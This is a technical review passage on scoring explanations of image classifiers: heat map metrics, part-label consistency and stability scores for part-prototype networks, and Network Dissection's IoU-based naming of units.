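*SCOUT* and deliberative explanations can use heat maps computed by any method. Wang and Vasconcelos tested five methods in 2023: plain gradients, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and SHAP. Score-CAM weights the network's internal maps without using gradients. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among image locations using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among a team.

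The four more complex methods always beat plain gradients, but usually only slightly, and none of the four was consistently best. The differences were smallest on ADE20K. The comparison for counterfactual explanations used only similar counter-classes, where a better heat map can help most.

Grad-CAM and integrated gradients need only gradients, which are quick to compute, and the scores gave no reason to use a slower method. The methods may still differ in quality in general, because the scores may be too coarse to separate them. Part points can't show whether a region follows the outline of a beak, and all five maps came from the same coarse layer of the network.

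The choice of confidence score mattered more. The separate predictor was clearly best for ordinary heat maps, deliberative explanations and counterfactual explanations with similar counter-classes. It had no clear advantage with random counter-classes, where the species are easy to tell apart. Counterfactual maps also beat ordinary heat maps by more when the species were similar, probably because the ordinary maps for two similar species cover nearly the same area.

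In the 2023 paper, Wang and Vasconcelos also compared their counterfactual explanations with those from CounteRGAN, which generates an altered image of the counter-class. No earlier method produced deliberative explanations, so they built a baseline. It slides a window over the photograph and searches a photograph of each of the two confusable species for patches that barely change the prediction when pasted into the window. Their method beat these alternatives on almost all measures. The sliding window sometimes picked the background, which makes sense because swapping one patch of sky for another barely changes a prediction.

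### Scores that need no threshold

Some measures avoid thresholds because of the problems they cause. The simplest is the pointing game, which counts a hit if the highest-scoring location in a heat map falls inside the target. The score is the share of images with a hit. If the target is a beak that covers 1% of the image, a random location has a 1% chance of hitting it.

The pointing game is easy to repeat, and its score is hard to inflate by enlarging the highlighted region. But it uses only the peak of the map, so a sharp map and one that covers the whole bird get the same score if their peaks coincide. Part points also need a tolerance, because the peak will almost never fall on the exact pixel. A natural choice would be to set a separate distance for each part, based on the spread of the workers' clicks in CUB-200-2011.

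Qi, Khorram and Li (2017), in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, use the whole map. The paper is an early version of the Oregon State work that measured how many parts a feature covers. CUB-200-2011 has no part masks, so they give each part an area by dividing the box around the bird into a Voronoi diagram, in which every pixel belongs to the nearest part point. Anything outside the box belongs to a sixteenth area, called "context".

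The program rescales the heat map so that its values add up to 1 and sums the heat in each area. It then averages these sums over the photographs of a species and computes the entropy:

*H* = −Σ<sub>p</sub> *S*<sub>p</sub> ln *S*<sub>p</sub>

Here *S*<sub>p</sub> is the average share of heat in area *p*, and *H* is at most ln 16, or about 2.77. Qi and colleagues call the measure locality, which is slightly confusing because lower values mean a more local map.

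Excitation backprop traces a prediction back through the network to the pixels. Its ordinary heat maps had an average entropy of 2.57, equivalent to an even spread over 13 of the 16 areas. Qi and colleagues derive five features from one layer of the classifier, and the maps for those features averaged 1.97, equivalent to about seven areas.

The improvement is substantial, but it probably can't go much further on this layer. The layer's individual units also averaged 1.97. Qi and colleagues take this as a sign that many units already combine several parts, but blurred maps and the closely spaced points on the head could also explain it.

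The Voronoi areas are a sensible use of point labels. They include heat that falls just outside the bird's outline, and they avoid the errors of an automatic segmentation. However, the area for a tail can contain more sky than tail, so heat on the sky next to the tail counts as being on the tail.

Because the program averages over photographs before it computes the entropy, it measures consistency as well as sharpness. If a feature's heat falls entirely on the beak in half the photographs and entirely on the tail in the others, *H* is ln 2, the same as if every map were split evenly between the two. Averaging first is appropriate for a feature that should represent one concept. For a heat map that explains a single prediction, it would be better to compute each photograph's entropy and then average.

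Locality clearly separates Qi and colleagues' features from excitation backprop on birds, but barely does so on scenes. Using the ADE20K object masks for ten kinds of room, they measured an average locality of 2.72 for their features and 2.76 for excitation backprop. They attribute the high values to the hundreds of object labels.

### Recent scores against whole-object masks

The largest recent gains are in IoU with masks of whole objects. Hirano and colleagues report these average scores for their Attention Lattice Adapter, a module that learns to produce a heat map from several layers of an image model:

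| Method | IoU on CUB-200-2011 | IoU on ImageNet-S |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Lattice Adapter | 0.693 | 0.379 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.161 | 0.218 |
| Score-CAM | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.062 | 0.215 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.038 | 0.215 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.000 | 0.007 |

The adapter outperforms the other methods by a wide margin on both datasets, and results from five repeated runs on birds varied by less than 0.01. The newest method it was compared with, Score-CAM, dates from 2020, so the table doesn't show whether the adapter also outperforms more recent methods.

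The comparison also depends on how the program turned each map into a mask, and Hirano and colleagues don't state a threshold. Integrated gradients tends to highlight scattered pixels, so a high threshold leaves specks that barely overlap with a bird, while a lower threshold or some smoothing could raise its IoU considerably. The scores need a baseline too. A mask that covers the whole image has an IoU equal to the object's share of the image, so if objects in ImageNet-S filled a fifth of the picture on average, that mask would score 0.2, about the same as four of the five older methods.

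An experiment in the same paper shows that whole-object IoU can rise while maps become less specific. Early versions of the adapter highlighted only small areas of a bird. To widen these areas, Hirano and colleagues updated the adapter only in every other round of training. The average IoU rose from 0.495 to 0.693, and the maps spread from particular areas to the entire bird.

However, the insertion score minus the deletion score fell only slightly, from 0.702 without the change to 0.697 with it. The wider maps fit the masks much better but were no better at identifying the pixels that affect the prediction. The smaller regions may even have explained the choice of species better, but only part labels could test that.

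## Scoring part-prototype networks with part labels

A part-prototype network learns example parts, called prototypes, during training. Each prototype should match the same part of the bird in every photograph. If a Cardinal prototype matches the crest in one photograph and the feet in the next, it doesn't represent any part, even if each match looks convincing on its own. A program can score a heat map on a single photograph because the map explains one prediction, but testing a prototype takes many photographs with the same parts marked, which CUB-200-2011 provides.

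### How the network reaches a decision

ProtoPNet, the first of these networks, dates from 2019, and most later ones build on it. An ordinary network first turns the photograph into a coarse grid and describes each cell with a vector, a list of numbers. A prototype is a vector of the same length. The network measures how similar the prototype is to every cell and keeps only the highest value:

*g*<sub>j</sub>(*x*) = max<sub>z</sub> Sim(*z*, *p*<sub>j</sub>)

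Here *p*<sub>j</sub> is prototype *j*, and *z* runs over the cells of photograph *x*. For CUB-200-2011, ProtoPNet learns ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all. A final layer computes a score for each species as a weighted sum of the 2,000 values. A close match with a Cardinal prototype raises the score for "Cardinal" and lowers the scores for other species.

Viewers can't interpret a prototype vector directly, so during training ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the most similar cell from a training photograph of the same species. The explanation shows the patch around that cell next to the matching patch of the new photograph. To find the matching patch, ProtoPNet enlarges the grid of similarities into a heat map the size of the photograph.

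This design does not force a prototype to match only one part. Training rewards correct species names and close matches between vectors, and a network can give two different parts similar vectors.

### The consistency score

In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022), Huang, Xue and colleagues proposed two scores based on part points. They used labels rather than experiments with people so that others could reproduce the results.

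The consistency score measures how reliably a prototype stays on one part. For each test image of the prototype's species, a program finds the peak of the enlarged similarity map and centres a box of 72 × 72 pixels on it. It then lists the part points inside the box. For each part *i*, it computes how often the box contains the part:

*a*<sub>j</sub>(*i*) = (images with part *i* inside the box) / (images with part *i* visible)

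A prototype is consistent if this share reaches a threshold *μ*, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.8, for at least one part. The network's score is the share of its *M* prototypes that are consistent:

*S*<sub>con</sub> = (1/*M*) Σ<sub>j</sub> **1**[max<sub>i</sub> *a*<sub>j</sub>(*i*) ≥ *μ*]

The bold **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the beak is visible in all 30 test images of a species. If the box contains the beak in 25 images, the share is 25/30, or 0.83, and the prototype passes. If it contains the beak in 23, the share is 0.77, and the prototype fails unless another part reaches 0.8.

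The result can depend on how the program treats hidden parts. The formula in the main paper divides by all the test images of the species, but Huang and colleagues explain in the supplement that they divide only by the images in which the part is visible. If the beak is hidden in two of the 30 images, a prototype with 23 hits scores 23/28, or 0.82, and passes, whereas it would fail with 23/30, or 0.77.

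Dividing by the number of images in which the part is visible is fairer, but the result can then depend on a part that is rarely visible. If the left leg is visible in only five images and the box contains it in four, the prototype counts as consistent, whatever it matches in the other 25. Requiring the part to be visible in a minimum number of images would prevent this.

Chance also affects the scores because there are so few images per species. A prototype that would land on the beak in 75% of all photographs of a species has about a 35% chance of reaching 24 out of 30. One that would land on it in 85% has about a 15% chance of falling short. These errors partly cancel out over 2,000 prototypes, but the result for a single prototype near the threshold isn't reliable.

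### The stability score

The stability score measures whether a prototype stays in place when a program adds random noise to the photograph. If *o*<sub>j</sub>(*x*) is the list of parts inside the box for photograph *x*, and *ξ* is the noise, then

*S*<sub>sta</sub> = (1/*M*) Σ<sub>j</sub> (1/*N*<sub>j</sub>) Σ<sub>x</sub> **1**[*o*<sub>j</sub>(*x*) = *o*<sub>j</sub>(*x* + *ξ*)]

where *N*<sub>j</sub> is the number of test images for the prototype's species. If the list stays the same in 24 of 30 images, the prototype contributes 0.8. There is no threshold to pass.

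The two lists must match exactly. If the box contains the beak, forehead and crown before the noise and only the beak and forehead after it, the prototype counts as unstable in that photograph, although it is still on the head. Two empty lists also match, so a prototype that always lands on the sky counts as perfectly stable, but its consistency is 0, which is one reason to read the scores together.

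Huang and colleagues also tried two other versions of the stability score. One replaces the random noise with noise designed to move the prototype's match. The other ignores the part points and requires the boxes before and after the noise to have an IoU of at least 0.8, which allows a sideways shift of at most eight pixels. On ResNet34, ProtoPNet's stability fell from 53.8% with the original score to 35.1% with the IoU rule, so many boxes must have moved noticeably without gaining or losing a part point.

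The IoU version needs no part labels, and it ranked the six networks in the same order as the original, except that two networks with almost equal scores swapped places. A hospital with X-rays labelled only by diagnosis could therefore measure stability, but not consistency.

### Results on birds

Huang and colleagues tested their own part-prototype network and five published ones, building each in turn on five ordinary networks, called backbones. The table gives the results for the ResNet34 backbone, and its last column gives the range of consistency scores across all five backbones. All figures are percentages.

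| Model | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy | Consistency, five backbones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 21.6 | 70.1 | 10.0–21.5 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 15.1–31.6 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 57.6 | 80.3 | 32.4–48.5 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 57.0 | 81.1 | 39.9–61.4 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 | 82.8 | 46.8–63.1 |
| Huang and colleagues | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0 | 56.5–72.0 |

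On every backbone, at least two-thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes failed. Researchers had for years presented such networks as interpretable by design on the basis of a few good examples, which can always be found among 2,000 prototypes.

The scores for ProtoTree and ProtoPool aren't strictly comparable with the rest, because these networks share prototypes among species. Huang and colleagues scored each ProtoTree prototype on the 30 images that activate it most, and each ProtoPool prototype on images of the species most strongly linked to it. ProtoTree's 30 images may show several species, which could make it harder for a prototype to activate on the same part in every image.

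Most of the improvement in the new model came from fairly ordinary changes. A different similarity function, a penalty for redundant prototypes and new training settings raised ProtoPNet's consistency on ResNet34 from 15.1% to 52.9%. Letting each prototype count only towards its own species raised it to 67.5%. In the original design, a prototype for a Chipping Sparrow's wing also lowers the score for a Field Sparrow, whose wing looks almost the same, so training pushes the prototype away from the wing. Finally, making the coarse grid preserve the layout of an earlier, more detailed layer added three percentage points.

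The models ranked in the same order on PartImageNet, where Huang and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, TesNet and their own model. Their model was the most consistent and ProtoPNet the least on all five backbones. This is better evidence of transfer than the localization results, though it covers only three models with large gaps between their scores.

#### Labels used in training

Huang and colleagues used no part labels in training, so their model's consistency didn't come from copying them. However, they followed ProtoPNet in cropping each photograph to a hand-drawn box around the bird. Drawing a box takes less work than marking 15 part points, but a team with only class labels doesn't have one. Cropping also removes most of the background, which a prototype could otherwise match.

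An ordinary classifier may already contain fairly consistent parts. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (Tan, Zhou and Chen, 2024) splits a trained classifier's internal activity for each species into three components, then adjusts them until they add up exactly to the classifier's weights for that species, so its predictions don't change. On ResNet34, 62.3% of these components were consistent, about four times ProtoPNet's share, even though the network had no special training for prototypes.

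Tan and colleagues report higher consistency than Huang and colleagues on every backbone, but they compare their method with a version of Huang's that lacks its last two changes. Huang's full version was more consistent than Tan's method on all five backbones, while Tan's components were more stable on four.

#### The link with accuracy

In the table, more accurate models generally have more consistent prototypes. Huang and colleagues also found that ProtoPNet classified a species better when more of its prototypes for that species were consistent, and that consistency rose during training. They argue that a network makes mistakes when it compares the head in one photograph with the stomach in another. If they are right, designers don't have to give up accuracy to get consistent prototypes.

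Accuracy and consistency are correlated across these models, but this doesn't show that consistency causes accuracy. Both improve with training, and newer designs may improve both for separate reasons. The correlation also doesn't hold for every design when only the backbone changes. TesNet's accuracy and consistency rank the five backbones in the same order, but ProtoPNet had its two highest consistency scores on ResNet152 and VGG19, where it was least accurate (78.0% on each). Accuracy is therefore an unreliable substitute for a consistency score computed from part labels.

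### Objections to the box and the threshold

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) uses both scores to test its own network, PixPNet, and lists several weaknesses in the scores. The first is that the size of the box is arbitrary and the same for every network. On a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a typical input size, the box covers about 10% of the image. It can hold several of the closely spaced points on the head at once, so a prototype can shift between the beak and the crown and still pass.

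A larger box can only make consistency easier to reach. A box as large as the photograph would contain every visible part, so all prototypes would be perfectly consistent and stable. Teams should therefore report the score for several box sizes, just as they would report precision for several region sizes.

The scores also need a baseline, such as a box fixed at the centre of every photograph. This box has a stability of 100% because noise can't move it. Its consistency might be fairly high too, since the cropped photographs put the bird's body near the centre. A prototype should score better than this box before anyone concludes that it recognises a part.

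The threshold of 0.8 is just as arbitrary, and it can exaggerate small differences. If all the prototypes in one network have a share of 0.79 and all those in another have 0.81, the first network scores 0% and the second 100%. Carmichael and colleagues recommend a soft score, which averages the shares without a threshold and would give 0.79 and 0.81. Most of the soft scores they computed were between 0.6 and 0.8, just below the threshold. The soft score is better for comparing networks and needs no extra labels.

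Carmichael and colleagues also object to counting left and right parts separately. A left wing and a right wing are the same kind of part, and training usually includes mirrored photographs, so the network learns to treat them alike. Suppose both wings are visible in all 30 test images, far enough apart that the box holds only one, and a prototype matches the left wing in 15 images and the right wing in the other 15. Each wing has a share of 0.5, so the prototype fails even though it always matches a wing. If the two labels are merged, the share is 1.

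The problem is smaller for birds in profile. If 15 images show only the left wing and 15 show only the right, dividing by the number of images where each wing is visible already gives each wing a share of 1.

Finally, the labels cover only bird parts, but prototypes can also learn to match the sea, branches or a person's hand. A prototype that always matches a branch may count as inconsistent because nobody marked branches. Or it may pass as a "leg" prototype, because a perched bird's legs are usually within 36 pixels of the branch.

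### Whether the highlighted patch is the one the network used

The most serious objection is that a box on the beak doesn't prove that the beak produced the match. The program places the box as if a cell in the top left of the grid described the top left of the photograph. But a cell's value can depend on any pixel in its receptive field, which averages 100% of the image for nearly all the published networks.

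Carmichael and colleagues point out that a network could even swap the rows and columns of its grid. The enlarged map would then highlight the wrong places.

PixPNet reduces the problem by taking its grid from an earlier layer, where each cell depends on a smaller area, and by mapping each cell to its exact receptive field. It loses some accuracy as a result. On uncropped bird images, a version whose cells each depend on about 10% of the image was 75.3% accurate, while one whose cells each depend on about 70% was 80.1% accurate.

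Carmichael and colleagues checked the new mapping with a relevance ordering test, which needs no part labels. The test works like the insertion score, but starts from a random image and tracks a prototype's similarity score instead of the class probability. The sooner the similarity recovers, the better the map identifies the pixels that matter. The table compares the original mapping with the new one on three backbones, each cut off at an intermediate layer.

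| Backbone | Mapping | Consistency (%) | Pixels needed for recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | Original | 48.1 | 84.1 |
| VGG13 | New | 66.9 | 13.0 |
| VGG16 | Original | 44.1 | 55.5 |
| VGG16 | New | 69.5 | 32.0 |
| ResNet50 | Original | 53.5 | 97.8 |
| ResNet50 | New | 47.9 | 72.8 |

Both rows in each pair describe the same trained network with the same prototypes. On VGG13, consistency rose by almost 19 points only because the program put the boxes elsewhere. The score therefore measures the mapping as well as the prototypes, and a low score may mean that a good prototype has its box in the wrong place.

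On ResNet50, the new mapping was better at finding the pixels that matter, but consistency fell by more than five points. A team that chose its mapping by consistency would have kept the worse one. It should choose the mapping with a test like relevance ordering before using the part labels to score the prototypes.

PixPNet's scores aren't directly comparable with those reported by Huang and colleagues. Carmichael and colleagues merged left and right parts for their own network but copied the other networks' scores from the earlier paper. The merging favours PixPNet, but using uncropped photographs probably lowers its scores.

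In 2023, Sacha and colleagues introduced a benchmark for spatial misalignment, which occurs when the highlighted pixels aren't the ones the network used. One of its measures tracks how the location of a prototype's match changes when pixels outside the highlighted patch are altered. If the match depended only on that patch, it wouldn't move.

### Purity

PIP-Net, a part-prototype network from 2023, introduced purity, another measure based on part labels. Among the patches that a prototype matches most strongly, purity is the share that contain the most common part. If the most common part is the tail and it appears in nine of the ten strongest matches, the purity is 0.9.

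Purity is a share, so it doesn't need the 0.8 threshold. It also suits prototypes that several species share, because the patches can come from any of those species. But it covers only a prototype's ten strongest patches. A prototype could match the tail in all ten and various other parts of the bird in every other photograph, and its purity would still be 1. A user who asks about an ordinary photograph is likely to see one of these weaker matches.

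It also doesn't solve the problem of part size. In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) criticise part-based measures on CUB-200-2011 for using a fixed-size box around a point to represent a whole part, and for considering only the patches that a prototype activates most.

### The scores on synthetic birds

Turbé and colleagues therefore measured consistency and stability on FunnyBirds instead, a dataset of computer-generated birds with an exact mask for each part (beak, eye, foot, tail and wing). They multiply a prototype's map by the prototype's importance for the class. If the result exceeds 0.1 anywhere inside a part's mask, they add the part to the prototype's list. They follow Huang and colleagues for the rest of the calculation and repeat it for each class in which the prototype contributes to the prediction.

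This removes the 72-pixel box and the separate left and right labels, but it adds an arbitrary number, 0.1, and still lets a prototype belong to several parts at once. A prototype whose map is above the limit over the whole bird has all five parts on its list every time, so it scores as perfectly consistent.

Turbé and colleagues compared their own network, ProtoFM, with three others. The table also gives the average number of prototypes behind each prediction and target sensitivity, a FunnyBirds measure of whether an explanation identifies the parts that distinguish the classes.

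| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability | Target sensitivity | Prototypes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2 |
| ProtoFM | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 6 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 20 |
| ProtoViT | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 504 |

PIP-Net has perfect consistency and the lowest possible target sensitivity. Its prototypes reliably stand for the same parts, which visual inspection by Turbé and colleagues supports, but they often don't show which features separated one class from another. For example, a prototype that always finds the foot can't explain why a bird is a Cardinal and not a Summer Tanager if the two species have the same feet.

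ProtoViT has the opposite profile, with a consistency very close to 0 and a stability very close to 1. Turbé and colleagues conclude that its prototypes move from part to part, but their scoring rule could also produce these scores. Each prediction uses 504 prototypes, so most may not be important enough to exceed 0.1 anywhere. Those prototypes would have empty lists, which give a consistency of 0 and a stability of 1. Reporting the share of empty lists would show which explanation is right.

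Stability differs little between the models here, with all four scoring at least 0.98. Huang and colleagues tested five backbones on real birds and found scores from about 20% to 72%. The synthetic birds have fewer parts, and none are as close together as the head points on real birds, so a small shift is less likely to change the list. The noise may also be weaker, because Turbé and colleagues wanted changes that people can't see.

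The results also weaken the case for a link between accuracy and consistency. When Turbé and colleagues removed the part of ProtoFM's training that encourages the model to assign a patch the same prototype after changes in colour and position, accuracy rose from 95.8% to 96.2%, but consistency fell from 0.65 to 0.41.

In a test on real photographs, people examined 50 random images for each of ProtoFM's 77 prototypes on CUB-200-2011. On average, 86% of a prototype's images fitted a single category, and for 17 prototypes, all 50 did. Because the categories weren't limited to labelled bird parts, one prototype could be identified as showing people, with 82% consistency, and another as showing text such as photographers' signatures. Part labels would have missed both. The signature prototype may be the most useful discovery, because it suggests that the network has learned something irrelevant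 to birds.

### The same names for different measures

*Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, AAAI 2026) also reports "consistency" and "stability", but neither score uses part labels. Its network, PCMNet, finds regions of varying size instead of fixed patches, so a 72-pixel box would suit it poorly. For each photograph, PCMNet outputs a vector of how strongly each learned concept is present.

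Their consistency is the average cosine similarity of these vectors, a measure that is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. It should be high between photographs of the same species and low between photographs of different species. To measure stability, they learn the concepts on ten subsets of the data, match them across subsets and compute how similar the vectors are.

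On birds, PCMNet's similarity within a species was 57.4%, compared with 51.5% for ProtoPNet and 42.3% for PIP-Net. An ordinary ResNet50 also scored 57.4%. PCMNet did much better than ResNet50 on the other half of the measure, similarity between species, with 3.4% against 25.5%.

These scores are easy to compute in any field that has class labels, but they compare how strongly concepts respond and ignore where. If a concept responds equally strongly to the beak in one photograph and the tail in the next, the vectors can be identical. PIP-Net had the most consistent prototypes on FunnyBirds, but the lowest within-species similarity of the models that Alehdaghi and colleagues tested on birds. The two evaluations used different datasets and measured different things, and only the one with part labels can detect a prototype that moves from the beak to the tail.

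## Scoring internal features against segmentation masks

Part-prototype networks are designed to learn example parts. An ordinary classifier has only units, the pattern detectors that make up each layer. For each photograph, a unit outputs a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly it responds at each location. Nobody assigns meanings to units during training, but a unit that responds strongly to lamps and little else can usefully be called a "lamp" unit. A program can check that name by outlining the areas where the unit responds strongly and comparing them with lamp masks that people drew.

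### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated both the naming and the checking. To get masks for as many concepts as possible, they combined five datasets into one called Broden. Its scenes come from ADE20K, its objects from ADE20K and Pascal-Context, its parts from ADE20K and Pascal-Part, its materials from OpenSurfaces, and its textures from the Describable Textures Dataset. A program also gave every pixel one of 11 colour names. One pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

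Broden has 1,197 labels, according to the longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017). The published counts by category add up to 1,376, probably because some labels belong to more than one category.

The procedure for each unit has five steps:

1. Run the network on every Broden image and record the unit's responses.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these responses exceed, counting all locations in all images.
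3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the masks and keep the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each label, add up the overlap between these pixels and the label's masks over all images, and divide by the total combined area. This gives one IoU for the whole dataset. Images with no label of the same category, such as materials, don't count.
5. Name the unit after the label with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

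A layer's score is the number of different labels its units receive, so two units labeled "lamp" count once. Each unit's threshold is set so that a fixed share of its responses exceeds it. Every unit therefore highlights about the same total area, which removes one of the main problems in comparing heat maps.

#### What an IoU of 0.04 admits

Suppose the images contain 100 million pixels, so the unit highlights 500,000 of them. Lamps also cover 500,000 pixels, and the two areas share 40,000. The IoU is then 40,000/960,000, or 0.042, and the unit is labeled a "lamp" unit, even though 92% of the pixels it highlights are not lamp and it misses 92% of the lamp pixels.

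The match is still far better than chance, since a random region of this size would share about 2,500 pixels with the lamps, for an IoU of 0.0025. The unit probably has something to do with lamps, but its name implies a much closer connection. A coincidental match is also more likely when the label is the best of 1,197 than when only one label is tested.

The same 0.04 threshold is too high for very common concepts. If a concept covers 20% of all pixels, a unit that highlights 0.5% of all pixels can't score above 0.5/20, or 0.025, even if every highlighted pixel is correct. For such a unit, no concept that covers more than an eighth of the pixels can reach 0.04. This could easily rule out a common colour, since every pixel has a colour name.

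Bau and colleagues found that using other thresholds changed the number of named units but not how the networks ranked. The threshold of 0.04 is therefore reasonable for comparing networks, but a reader who wants to rely on a particular unit's name needs to see its IoU.

### Whether the metric catches a wrong name

Bau and colleagues also had people check the names. For each unit, raters saw 15 images with the patches that activated it most highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of them. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of descriptions written by people. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only units that raters had already found interpretable, which included 194 of the 256 units in the last layer.

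This kind of check can't detect a name that is too general, because raters see only images that activate the unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with a unit that responds only to pets, tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Proposed name | Share of activating images that show the concept | Share of the concept's images that activate the unit | IoU |
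|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The raters' check corresponds to the first column of scores, where "animal" scores as high as "pet". The second column has the opposite fault, giving full marks to "dog" and "cat" as well. Only IoU ranks "pet" above the other names. If we treat the unit as a detector of the concept, the first column is precision and the second is recall. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the name as a prediction of when the unit will respond.

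They turned this example into two tests and applied them to 18 metrics, using units from vision and language models. One test deletes half of a concept's labels at random, and the other adds random labels until there are twice as many. A useful metric should give the correct name a lower score after either change. IoU fell for 93.6% of units in the first test and 99.8% in the second. The share of activating images that show the concept never fell when labels were added. Only IoU, F1 (which combines precision and recall), correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve passed both tests.

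Oikarinen and colleagues then used units whose function they already knew, such as the output unit for a class, and measured how reliably each metric scored correct names above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0, correlation scored 0.88, IoU 0.81 and the raters' measure 0.67. Correlation probably did better than IoU because it uses the strength of every response, while IoU reduces each response to on or off. A team with masks could report both correlation and IoU without extra labelling.

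### What the counts of named units showed

Earlier research had suggested that random mixtures of units were as easy to interpret as single units. If so, naming individual units would make little sense. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, which replaces each of the 256 units with a different mixture of all 256. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network can make exactly the same predictions.

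The rotated layer matched 80% fewer labels than the original units did. This is strong evidence that training aligns units with nameable concepts more than chance would, and that two networks with identical accuracy can have very different scores. The number of labels the rotated layer still matched is a useful baseline for random mixtures of units.

Among architectures, ResNet had the most named concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau and colleagues suggest that deeper networks allow more interpretable units. That may be true, but this comparison doesn't isolate depth, because the networks also differ in width. ResNet-152 has 2,048 units in its last convolutional layer and AlexNet has 256, so ResNet has eight times as many chances to match a label. When Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's last layer, it matched more labels with almost no change in accuracy, though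 widening it further added few new ones.

Networks trained on scenes matched more labels than networks trained on the objects in ImageNet. Networks trained without human labels, for example by solving image puzzles, had many texture units but few object units. One that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour units, which makes sense because its input had no colour.

Batch normalization, which rescales a layer's responses during training, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of named concepts.

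### Combinations of concepts and of units

Many units respond to several unrelated things. In 2020, Mu and Andreas introduced compositional explanations, which describe such units with short logical formulas such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". A program combines the masks according to each formula and searches for the formula with the highest IoU.

Suppose a unit highlights 500,000 pixels, of which 200,000 are on cats and 200,000 on dogs, and each animal covers 400,000 pixels in total. The IoU is 200,000/700,000, or 0.29, for "cat" and 400,000/900,000, or 0.44, for "cat OR dog". The longer formula describes this unit better, but a higher IoU alone doesn't prove that. Allowing longer formulas never lowers the best IoU in an exhaustive search, because the short formulas are still included, and there are so many more formulas than labels that one could fit well by chance. A fair test would find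 the formula on one set of images and score it on another.

A concept can also be spread over several units. Net2Vec, another extension of Network Dissection, uses the masks to learn a weighted mixture of units for each concept, so it can find concepts that no single unit matches. But a mixture trained to outline lamps may score well because the layer contains enough information about lamps, even if the network never uses that mixture.

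#### Comparing methods that select features

*FICNN* (2023), a survey of methods for interpreting image networks, found that almost all the other methods that produce visual explanations offered only examples. The few that reported numbers used different measures, so nobody could compare them directly.

A protocol presented at the computer vision conference WACV in 2023 scores such methods on a common scale. It compares ProtoPNet with VEBI, which selects the units relevant to each class, and with a method that learns "topics", directions shared by all classes. The protocol turns each method's features into heat maps, thresholds them, and computes their IoU with masks of bird parts or face parts. The comparison covers three networks trained on CUB-70, a smaller version of CUB, and three trained on CelebA. VEBI had the best coverage on two of the three bird networks and two of the three face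 networks. The topic method did poorly on birds but was competitive on faces.

For each part, the protocol sums the IoUs of a method's maps that pass a minimum, then divides by the total number of passing maps from all methods. Suppose one method has 30 passing maps with an average IoU of 0.5 and another has 10 with an average of 0.8. The first scores 15/40, or 0.38, and the second 8/40, or 0.20, although its maps fit the part much better. Adding a third method with many passing maps would lower both scores. The protocol can therefore rank methods within one experiment, but its scores can't be compared between papers.

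It also had to modify the methods to make them comparable. For example, VEBI normally uses all layers, but here it used only the last convolutional layer. The results are for these modified versions, not for the methods as published.

### Concepts that have no label

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that responds perfectly to a concept missing from Broden counts as uninterpretable. A low score can therefore mean either that the unit has no clear meaning or that Broden has no label for what it responds to.

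This could also bias comparisons between networks. Much of Broden comes from photographs of scenes, so its vocabulary probably suits networks trained on scenes better than those trained on ImageNet, which has more than a hundred breeds of dog. A unit that responds only to terriers might at best match "dog", with a low IoU because it doesn't respond to other breeds. This may explain some of the advantage of scene networks.

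Using labels from a different domain can be worse than having none. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) examined a network trained to recognise the bird species in CUB-200-2011. When the search for explanations used ADE20K's images and human masks, it labelled some units "pool table" (IoU 0.33) or "car" (IoU 0.22). These labels can't explain what the units do in recognising birds.

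La Rosa and Gilpin replace the human-made masks with masks from an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which takes any list of words and marks the image regions that match each one. This lets them use the bird photographs themselves, with labels for species, colours, shapes and parts. They divide each unit's responses into five ranges by strength and find a formula of up to three concepts for each range.

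These are the average IoUs for the strongest responses, where "fixed vocabulary" means a segmentation model that knows only the labels it learned in training:

| Source of masks | Scene network, ADE20K images | Bird network |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.070 | 0.052 (ADE20K images) |
| Fixed vocabulary | 0.065 | 0.029 |
| Open vocabulary | 0.079 | 0.077 |

On ADE20K, the open-vocabulary masks gave a slightly higher IoU than the human masks. Each score measures overlap with a different set of masks, so the higher one may reflect two neural networks outlining objects in similar ways rather than better names. For the strongest responses, the explanations from human and open-vocabulary masks shared just 56% of their concepts. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player", but the segmentation model also labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines.

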